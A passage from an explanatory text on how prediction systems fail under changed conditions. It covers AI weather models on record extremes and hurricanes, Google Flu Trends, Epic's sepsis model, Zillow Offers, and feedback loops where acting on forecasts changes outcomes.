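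With the threshold at the old record, all four AI models did better than ECMWF's ensemble on temperature. In forecasts two days ahead, their scores were 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three models did 16% to 19% better, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, did 29% worse.

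The researchers then raised the threshold in steps, measured in standard deviations of the month's highest temperature across years. Two steps beyond the old heat record, the AI models' advantage two days ahead grew to between 55% and 62%. This is limited evidence against a ceiling, because only 28 cases were that extreme and some may belong to the same heatwave. ECMWF's ensemble gave such heat about eight times the probability that its actual frequency justified, so the AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts scored 18% worse than ECMWF's. Scoring only those cases favours a system that exaggerates the probability of extreme heat, but the result still leaves little direct evidence that AI models are better at forecasting the most extreme heat when it occurs.

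The evidence for extreme cold is better. WeatherNext 2 had about half the error score of ECMWF's ensemble on cold events that occurred two steps beyond the record. For wind, the AI models' advantage faded as events went further beyond the record and lead times grew. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast scored about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble on ten-day forecasts of wind events two steps beyond the record, and only ArchesWeatherGen kept its lead throughout.

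### Which data count as the truth?

Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so researchers check forecasts against an estimate of the weather. Two common choices are ERA5 and HRES-fc0, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both.

Models tend to score best against the kind of data they were trained on, so the choice of reference data can change which model comes out ahead. Wessel and colleagues' main results use HRES-fc0, which Google's operational models were further trained on. When they used ERA5 instead, the AI models' lead mostly disappeared, and ECMWF's ensemble had better Brier scores for records at midnight Greenwich time. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 for their main results. When they switched to HRES-fc0, the three models trained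 only on ERA5 generally fell behind at the old heat record, though they mostly regained their lead at thresholds further above it.

The choice of reference data also affects the original finding. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of checking ERA5-trained models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, checking every model against the same data. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but larger errors when checked against HRES-fc0. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either dataset.

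Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, which offer a more independent test. The AI ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 7% to 10% better than those of ECMWF's raw ensemble three days ahead, and 16% to 19% better three and a half days ahead. The AI ensembles still missed about half the station records entirely, with 50% to 52% above every forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's. Both results support the AI models' lead over the raw ensemble. A forecast for a whole grid cell probably smooths out some of the local heat that a single station measures.

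### Which claims survive?

The finding that single-forecast AI models understate record-breaking weather still holds, and anyone planning from one of them should expect this error. It is much less certain that a ceiling on the values they can predict causes it, because a perfect forecast of the mean would show a similar pattern. The strongest remaining evidence for a weakness in these models concerns wind.

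Zhang and colleagues also expected probabilistic AI models to have similar difficulties, since these models learn from the same historical data. So far, that expectation looks too pessimistic for temperature. But in both replies, the main results for probabilistic models come from a single year, 2022, and Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. A model can have such limits and still beat a physics-based ensemble that has faults of its own.

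Sun and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that AI models can fail on events beyond anything in their training data. The models trained with and without strong storms had the same design and training method, so a tendency to forecast the mean can't explain the difference between them. But the experiment covers one older model and one kind of storm, and nobody has shown whether a newer probabilistic model would fail in the same way. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments of this kind.

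Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, says in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. If he means that they are more accurate, the results for heat in 2022 make that doubtful. But weather services can't yet do without physics-based systems, because most AI models depend on them for training data and for the estimate of current weather from which each forecast starts.

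### Forecasting hurricanes

Wessel and colleagues leave the question open for events such as hurricanes. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three newer probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They scored each ensemble by how much probability it gave to the storms' actual positions.

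In the earlier group, GenCast did better than ECMWF's ensemble on 68% of the storms researchers could score, and FourCastNet 3 did better on 58%. In 2025, the operational version of GenCast did better on 78%, and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better on about 90%. The 2025 figures cover 41 storms because the researchers excluded any storm that too few forecasts in at least one ensemble had reproduced.

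The AI models were worse at forecasting the storms' strength. In 2025, both models forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and medium lead times, while ECMWF's ensemble was closer to the observed winds. This may be partly because ERA5, which they were trained on, understates the strongest winds in cyclones. The models did reproduce the link between stronger winds and lower pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, close to the −0.88 in HRES-fc0. Because Chalumeau and colleagues chose only storms that occurred, their test can't measure how often the models predict hurricanes that never form.

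A model can forecast a storm's path well without learning much about extreme storms. The path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the models trained without strong storms predicted paths about as well as the others. Unusual paths are harder to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

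Evacuation planners use a hurricane's path to help determine which towns are at risk, and its strength to help determine whether people need to leave. The US National Hurricane Center, which has used AI models since June 2025, added Google DeepMind's model in 2026 to some of the blended forecasts that guide its predictions of track and intensity, according to The Straits Times. According to DeepMind's own research, the model adds about a day of accuracy, so its three-day forecasts are as good as two-day forecasts used to be. The model can also generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm, and a week before Hurricane Isaias formed, it predicted that the storm could develop.

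Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations division, said that the AI models "performed quite well for track" during Isaias, which struck the southeastern United States in October 2026. But he warned that individual models can "wildly flip" their track or intensity from one run to the next. The simulated car in the previous section drove jerkily for a similar reason, but an evacuation is much harder to reverse than a turn of the wheel. The center's specialists therefore judge which models best capture a given storm and blend them. They also check live aircraft and satellite data for the storm's current structure.

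## What happened when prediction systems in use met changed conditions?

Most prediction systems are harder to check than weather forecasts. Outsiders usually hear about errors only when a system fails badly or a researcher gets access to the records. The evidence about a flu tracker, a hospital alarm and a house-buying business is enough to work out roughly what went wrong and how much of it distribution shift explains.

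### Estimating flu from web searches

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu by asking nearly 3,000 healthcare providers what share of their patients have a fever with a cough or sore throat. It publishes the figures six days after each week ends, and late reports can change them for weeks. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the same share from web searches within about a day. Google took the 50 million most common US searches from 2003 to 2007, tested how closely each one followed the CDC's figures, and kept the best 45 (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*). Health officials use such figures to prepare for outbreaks, and researchers fed Google's estimates into their own flu forecasts.

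Olson and colleagues compared the estimates Google published at the time with the CDC's national figures. The last column gives R², which measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relation, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Outbreak | Peak share of visits, CDC | Peak share of visits, Google | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.91 |
| Swine flu, autumn 2009 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.98 |
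| Winter 2012/13 | 6.1% | 10.6% | 0.90 |

In spring 2009, Google's estimates implied almost no flu above the normal seasonal level, only about 3% of the excess the CDC recorded. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%. The estimates still had a high R² because this measure of correlation ignores scale. An estimate that is always a tenth of the true value scores 1. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) had concluded in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a joint evaluation by Google and the CDC, that the original model performed well in the pandemic. Olson and colleagues blame that conclusion on the evaluation's reliance on correlation.

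Swine flu arrived in spring and mostly infected younger people, unlike the outbreaks in the training data. Google's flu model had probably learned to detect winter as well as flu. Many of the 50 million candidate searches would match the flu figures by luck or because they followed the same calendar, and Google's engineers had already removed some about high school basketball. Such searches are harmless as long as flu comes in winter. The spring error was therefore partly a learning error that went unnoticed until an outbreak came outside winter.

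Google refitted the model in September 2009 with data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic, and the model did well that autumn. It greatly overestimated flu in the winter of 2012/13. Olson and colleagues suspect that news coverage changed how people searched and when they went to the doctor. This would be concept shift, because the same number of searches would correspond to fewer doctor visits. But a brief scare can't be the whole explanation, since the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google was also changing its search engine in those years. For example, it began suggesting related searches, which could increase searches about flu treatments even if flu didn't increase. Google hadn't disclosed the model's search terms, so nobody outside the company could tell how much each cause contributed.

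Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014, then ended the service in 2015 without giving a reason. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that the service's reputation for failure is mostly undeserved. Earlier studies had compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, but during an outbreak officials have only the CDC's first figures, which also contain errors. Google's average squared error was 33 times that of the CDC's first figures in 2012/13, and about 2.5 times in the five other seasons from 2009 to 2015.

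Kandula and Shaman also showed that a simple correction would have removed most of the 2012/13 error. For each week, they trained a model to predict the CDC's figure from Google's latest estimate and both sources' figures for the previous three weeks, using only data available at the time. The correction reduced the average squared error in 2012/13 from 5.75 to 0.62, and cut the error by 44% in the other four seasons they tested. They designed it years later, when the failure was already known, but they report that their own search-based estimates had no large errors in 2017/18 and 2018/19, which were both unusually large outbreaks. Google's mistake was therefore more that it left its estimates uncorrected, while the CDC published the figures needed to correct them every week, than that it used searches.

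### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores every patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a score is high enough. Staff may then order tests or start antibiotics.

Researchers usually judge sepsis prediction models by the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis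 Prediction Model*, 2021).

At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also found that the model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or 7% of all the patients with sepsis.

Differing definitions of sepsis, rather than distribution shift, probably explain most of the Epic model's drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 at a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on this definition by recognising patients whose doctors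 already suspect sepsis, and the first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the CDC's and Medicare's, and discarded any score produced after a clinician had intervened.

Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about definitions. Distribution shift may still have contributed, because hospitals bill for sepsis differently. But the comparison involves different definitions as well as different hospitals, and it doesn't show that the model got worse over time.

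### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

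| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. If the only missing patients had been ones who never set off an alert, the 953 daily alerts would have covered 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The rest of the increase, from 14% to 21%, came from additional alerts.

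The extra alerts weren't necessarily wrong, since more than a quarter of the people in hospital in the first wave of COVID-19 died or needed a transfer to intensive care. Wong and colleagues found a large change in the model's output but did not measure its accuracy, so their figures can't establish how much its error grew. They stopped counting in April 2020, too early to tell whether alerts would return to normal.

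Many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, but COVID-19 is viral, so a correct warning that a patient was getting worse could prompt the wrong treatment. Handling 43% more alerts a day would also have taken time from nurses who had little to spare.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of the first version's simple formula, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients' records. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

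Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had adjusted it to its own patients. They set a separate threshold for each system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
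|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version did better at every site, and because the patients were the same, the improvement can't be due to easier cases. The new version also did about as well as Epic had reported, or better, whereas the 2021 results fell short of Epic's figures.

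Doctors saw the new version's alerts, which may have made the model look more accurate than it is. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and these count towards the study's definition of sepsis. The researchers doubt that this effect was large, because the rate of recorded sepsis stayed close to its historical level. They also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that point. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis.

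Sepsis rates alone don't explain the differences between sites. At MetroHealth, where sepsis was least common, 20% of flagged patients had it, compared with 13% at Michigan, even though rarer sepsis should by itself lower the share of correct alarms. The patients must also differ between sites. Michigan and Oregon treat complicated cases, and more of their patients develop sepsis later in their stay, when it is harder to predict. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department.

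A threshold that suits one hospital can be badly wrong for another. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's performance declined over time. Nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system trained a new version of the model on patients from January to May 2023, then had it score new patients from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians the results. The researchers calculated the AUC for each week and detected no decline. This is encouraging because the training data were already about a year old, but the test lasted less than six months and missed most of the winter, when a surge in flu or other infections might have changed the mix of patients.

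The choice of sepsis definition mattered more than the passage of time. Over the same 198,494 visits, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.85 with the CDC's definition, 0.89 with the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, and 0.94 with one based on Medicare's quality rules. This range is nearly as wide as the gap between the highest and lowest AUCs among the health systems in the four-site study.

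How researchers count predictions can matter even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), evaluated the new version in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system, which used it without local adjustment. The usual method counts each stay once, taking the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. By this method, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one.

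The other method tested, at every hour of a hospital stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates a model's performance because it uses hindsight to choose which scores to count. It also ignores false alerts earlier in the stays of patients who later develop sepsis.

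They then simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for too many alerts. This reduced the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. The four-site study found a smaller drop when it scored individual predictions, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours, so the size of the effect depends on the hospital, the version of the model or the details of the method. Two evaluations of an unchanged model can give very different results even when the patients have not changed.

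### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business, Zillow Offers, that bought, renovated and resold houses. To decide what to pay for a house, it had to forecast the resale price months ahead. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow (2021) reduced the value of its stock of homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to resell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter.

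The company closed the business and announced it would lay off a quarter of its staff of more than 6,400. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

The write-down averages about $31,000 per home across all 9,680 homes. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. The average write-down was therefore about 8% of that price. This is only a rough guide to the forecast error, because the write-down depends on what Zillow chose to pay as well as what it predicted.

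An error of this size on one house is an ordinary business risk. If the errors for different homes are independent, with a standard deviation of $20,000, the error in the average of 9,680 homes has a standard deviation of only about $200. But if the market turns and every forecast is $20,000 too high, buying more homes doesn't reduce the average error, and the company loses about $194 million on the 9,680 homes. A write-down as large as Zillow's suggests that many of its errors were in the same direction.

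A turn in the market would produce such errors, but so could better-informed sellers. An owner knows about the damp in the cellar and can refuse any offer that is too low. The company then buys mostly the houses it has overvalued, much as the optimiser's curse leads a planner to pick overestimated options. As an extreme case, suppose Zillow's estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of $20,000, it offers exactly what it estimates, and every owner knows the true value. Half of the owners accept, and Zillow overpays them by an average of

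20,000 × √(2/π) ≈ $16,000.

If prices weaken, the owners know it, and Zillow's estimates are $20,000 too high on average, the share of owners who accept rises to 84% and the average overpayment to about $25,800. The company therefore buys the most houses when its forecasts are too high, and its loss per 100 offers grows from $0.8 million to $2.2 million.

Real owners know less than this, and many will accept a lower price for a quick sale. The housing market also always has informed sellers, so a buyer can allow for them by lowering all its offers. They could add to a buyer's losses when the market shifts, but they don't easily explain why one quarter's purchases went so wrong.

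Management's choices probably mattered more than the sellers' knowledge. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow Offers' quarterly revenue rose 531% from a year earlier to $1.17 billion. The business was buying three houses for every one it sold. When it stopped signing new purchase contracts in October, it blamed a renovation backlog and limited capacity, not its forecasts. These limits also delayed sales, which meant it had to forecast prices further ahead.

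Zillow also expected most of its fourth-quarter losses to come from homes it had not yet bought. It had presumably already signed contracts for them, so a better forecast would have come too late to help. A slower buyer with the same model would have had fewer houses to write down when prices fell short of the forecast. Zillow's figures don't show how much of the loss came from a shift in the market, but the forecast error became a reason to close the business because the company had bought so many homes so quickly.

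### What the records leave out

Counting published failures is an unreliable way to estimate how often prediction systems fail, because failures may be reported more often than successes. Suppose hospitals and companies use 100 such systems and ten fail. If people write about half of the failures but only one in 20 of the successes, there will be about five reports of failure and four or five of success. Someone counting the reports would conclude that more than half of the systems had failed, when the true share is 10%. Google Flu Trends became known for its failure in the winter of 2012/13, while its accurate national estimates for autumn 2009 attracted much less attention.

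The studies of the revised sepsis model help because the hospitals were chosen before the results were known, but those hospitals are still unusual. They had researchers who could check the model, and most had first adjusted it to their own patients. The model might do worse at a small hospital that installs it and never tests it, and that hospital would be unlikely to publish the result.

Several things usually change at once. Google changed its search engine while the news was changing how people searched, and COVID-19 emptied some hospital beds while filling others with sicker patients. To separate such causes, researchers need the model's inputs and outputs from the time, which companies often don't share. Four health systems kept recording the old sepsis model's scores after they stopped using them for alerts, which allowed a rare direct comparison under the same conditions.

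It is even harder to know what would have happened without the model. For flu, the CDC's first figures show what officials would have relied on instead, but nobody knows what human valuers would have offered for the houses Zillow bought in the same months. Olson and colleagues did not trace any particular bad decision to Google's estimates, so the harm those errors caused is unknown.

When a sepsis model misses a case, the miss does harm only if staff would otherwise have caught the case or if they relied on the alarm. A correct alert helps only if it changes the treatment. Wong and colleagues measured how well the revised model predicted sepsis, but they didn't design their study to show whether the model saved lives.

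## What happens when acting on a forecast changes the outcome?

An earlier section described how a planner can cause a distribution shift by searching for unusual actions. A forecast can also cause one by changing what people do. For example, if a model predicts that a patient will go into septic shock, doctors will try to prevent it, and if they succeed the prediction will turn out wrong. This doesn't happen with a forecast of rain, which doesn't affect whether it rains.

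*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two ways that acting on a forecast can change the outcome. In one example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal. The forecast is *self-defeating* because it prompted the treatment that prevented the low blood pressure.

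In the other example, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. This is a *self-fulfilling* forecast, because it helped cause the death it predicted. After retraining on such cases, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance. If ECMO has since improved, nobody finds out, because no one in the group receives it.

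### Accuracy can rise while patients do worse

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the clinic decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, so the clinic stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose treatment are the ones it was helping.

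Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with it and 30% without. For comparison, suppose another hospital starts giving a preventive drug to the half of its patients at high risk, which cuts their risk of death from 40% to 20%. The other half's risk stays at 10%. The table shows the effect on deaths and on the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk.

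| New policy | Deaths before | Deaths after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours | 40% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Give the drug to high-risk patients | 25% | 15% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes become more different and falls when they become more similar. Withholding radiotherapy makes the worse-off group do worse, which makes the patients easier to rank. A hospital that judged these policies by AUC would keep the harmful one and might drop the one that saves lives.

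*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* demonstrates the same misleading decline with a published model of hospital records. The researchers simulated clinicians treating flagged patients and preventing some bad outcomes. The model's measured AUC fell as the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model itself was no worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful responses to alerts could also explain some low AUCs in real hospitals, such as the sepsis model's.

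The change in AUC is more informative to someone who knows how the hospital treated patients before. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' setting, the new policy changes treatment for only one of two groups, so a rise or fall in AUC shows whether that group's outcomes got better or worse. This works only if a single yes-or-no feature divides the patients, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. The researchers recommend using the change in AUC to check past deployments, not to approve new ones.

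Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model gives a group a 50% chance of survival, and 50% survive both before and after the hospital starts using it. The model is calibrated in both periods, but either the hospital didn't change how it treated these patients or the change didn't affect their survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. That goes too far when treatment affects more than survival. If the clinic had stopped radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 70% and those patients would have avoided the side effects.

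A more reliable test is to randomly choose which caregivers can use the model, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that these trials are the gold standard but warn that they can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### When a model retrains on its own effects

Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of death without treatment, and treatment halves the risk. A hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. Its first model, trained on untreated patients, predicts a 40% risk for the group. The hospital therefore treats them, and 20% die. Developers then train a new model on these treated patients, and it predicts a 20% risk, so the hospital stops treating the group and the risk returns to 40%.

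| Patients in the training data | Reported risk | Does the hospital treat? | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| Treated | 20% | No | 400 |
| Untreated | 40% | Yes | 200 |

If the hospital keeps retraining the model, an average of 300 patients per 1,000 will die, compared with 200 if it had kept the first model. Each new model is accurate for the patients in its training data, but its predictions change how the hospital treats later patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes this problem.

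The developers could avoid the cycle by recording who received treatment and including that information in the model. The model would then estimate two risks for the group, 40% without treatment and 20% with it. The hospital could base its decision on the 20-point difference, which doesn't disappear when treatment begins. Balcarcel and colleagues call this approach *prediction under intervention*.

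Estimating a treatment's effect requires data on both treated and untreated patients. If a hospital treats everyone in a group, only old records show what happens without treatment, and these may go out of date. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, derive a general version of this trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

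Recording the treatment isn't enough if doctors treat sicker patients more often. Suppose half the group is severely ill, with a 60% risk of death without treatment and a 30% risk with it. For the other half, the risks are 20% and 10%. The average risk is still 40% without treatment and 20% with it. If doctors treat 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others, 26% of treated patients die, compared with 28% of untreated ones. The treatment then appears to reduce the risk by two percentage points instead of 20.

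If the records include severity, the developers can compare patients within each half and then average the results, which gives 40% and 20% again. If doctors judged severity by something that isn't in the records, this correction fails. Data from a randomised trial would avoid the problem because doctors in the trial don't choose who gets the treatment.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests the simpler precaution of giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In this example, the reported risk would stay closer to 40%, but the model would have less data to learn from.

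### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of feedback mathematically. Let θ be a model's settings and D(θ) the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using the model. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it helps to create:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with each case Z drawn from D(θ).

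A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again.

These can be different models. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples is a bank that charges higher interest to risky borrowers, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the probability of default in one group is

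p = 0.7 + 0.2(f − 0.5),

where f is the bank's forecast. A first forecast of 70% leads to 74% defaulting. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, which leads to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%. This forecast is stable because exactly 75% of borrowers then default.

A forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error than the stable forecast (0.183 compared with 0.188), even though only 77% of borrowers then default. The higher forecast causes more of them to default, and outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%. The "optimal" forecast therefore overstates the default rate, which the stable one does not, and is worse for the borrowers.

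Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The number γ is the least curvature of the loss as the settings vary, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change with the settings or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example this factor is 0.2, so a forecast that starts 5 points too low is 1 point too low after one round and 0.2 points too low after two.

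The hospital example doesn't meet the condition. When the reported risk crosses 30%, the hospital changes the whole group's treatment at once, so a tiny change in the model can double the number of deaths. No stable model exists, and the reported risk alternates between 40% and 20%. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that also training on data from earlier rounds leads to a stable model in a wider range of problems. In the hospital example, averaging all past rounds would keep the reported risk near 30%, but the hospital would keep starting and stopping treatment.

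Even where the theorem applies, the stable model may be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close when the data depend only weakly on the model, under some further conditions on the loss. With stronger feedback, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. The loss also measures only prediction error, so a low value doesn't mean that patients or borrowers are better off.

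The theorem also assumes that using the same model twice would produce the same data, which rules out outside events such as a recession. A developer has only a limited sample from each round, and in Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for finite samples, halving the permitted distance from the stable model multiplies the data needed by about 2 once for each variable, or by roughly 1,000 for ten variables.

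### Outcomes that past decisions hide

A decision can also affect which outcomes people see. A lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%. If the model predicts 6% for a group whose true risk is 15%, the lender makes the loans, sees the defaults and can correct the model. If the model predicts 15% for a group whose true risk is 6%, the lender refuses them all and gets no evidence that the model was wrong. Predictions that are too pessimistic can therefore go uncorrected for much longer.

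Lenders can try to infer how refused applicants would have behaved and add those guesses to the training data. Kozodoi (2024) found in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that this improved credit models only modestly. Adjusting the evaluation for the missing applicants helped more. When the lender used the adjusted evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept, profit rose by about 8%.

Shops have a similar problem, because sales can't exceed stock. Suppose daily demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 loaves, and a shop orders the average of its recent sales. If it stocks 100, it sells 80, 100 or 100, an average of 93. If it then stocks 93, average sales fall to 89, and stocking 89 lowers them to 86. The orders fall towards 80, although average demand is still 100.

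The cake shop from an earlier section can get stuck too, even though it orders the 60% quantile instead of the mean. If it mistakenly cuts its order from 105 to 90, it will sell out on most days. The 60% quantile of its recorded sales will then be 90, so 90 will seem to be the right order. If the shop also recorded which days it sold out, it would at least know that demand on those days was 90 or more.

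Airlines face a harder version of this problem, because their decisions also change what customers buy. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) describes an airline that uses past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to reserve for full-fare passengers. Some passengers would pay full fare but buy cheap tickets when they can. If the airline offers more cheap seats, full-fare sales fall, so it forecasts less full-fare demand and reserves even fewer seats for the next flight.

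In one simulation, a plane has 100 seats and a cheap ticket costs 70% of the full fare. On average, 50 customers want only cheap tickets, 50 want only full-fare tickets and 50 will take either. The airline's model leaves out the flexible group. According to that model, the airline should reserve 70 seats for full-fare customers, but the best number is 95. The airline starts by reserving all 100 seats and then keeps updating the number from its sales. In all ten runs, the number falls to the worst possible value, which earns about 71 full fares per flight, compared with about 97 under the best policy.

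Counting the customers who arrive after the plane is full doesn't necessarily prevent the spiral. Flexible passengers who bought cheap tickets still don't appear in the full-fare figures, so the airline needs a model of how customers choose between fares.

### Measuring the feedback

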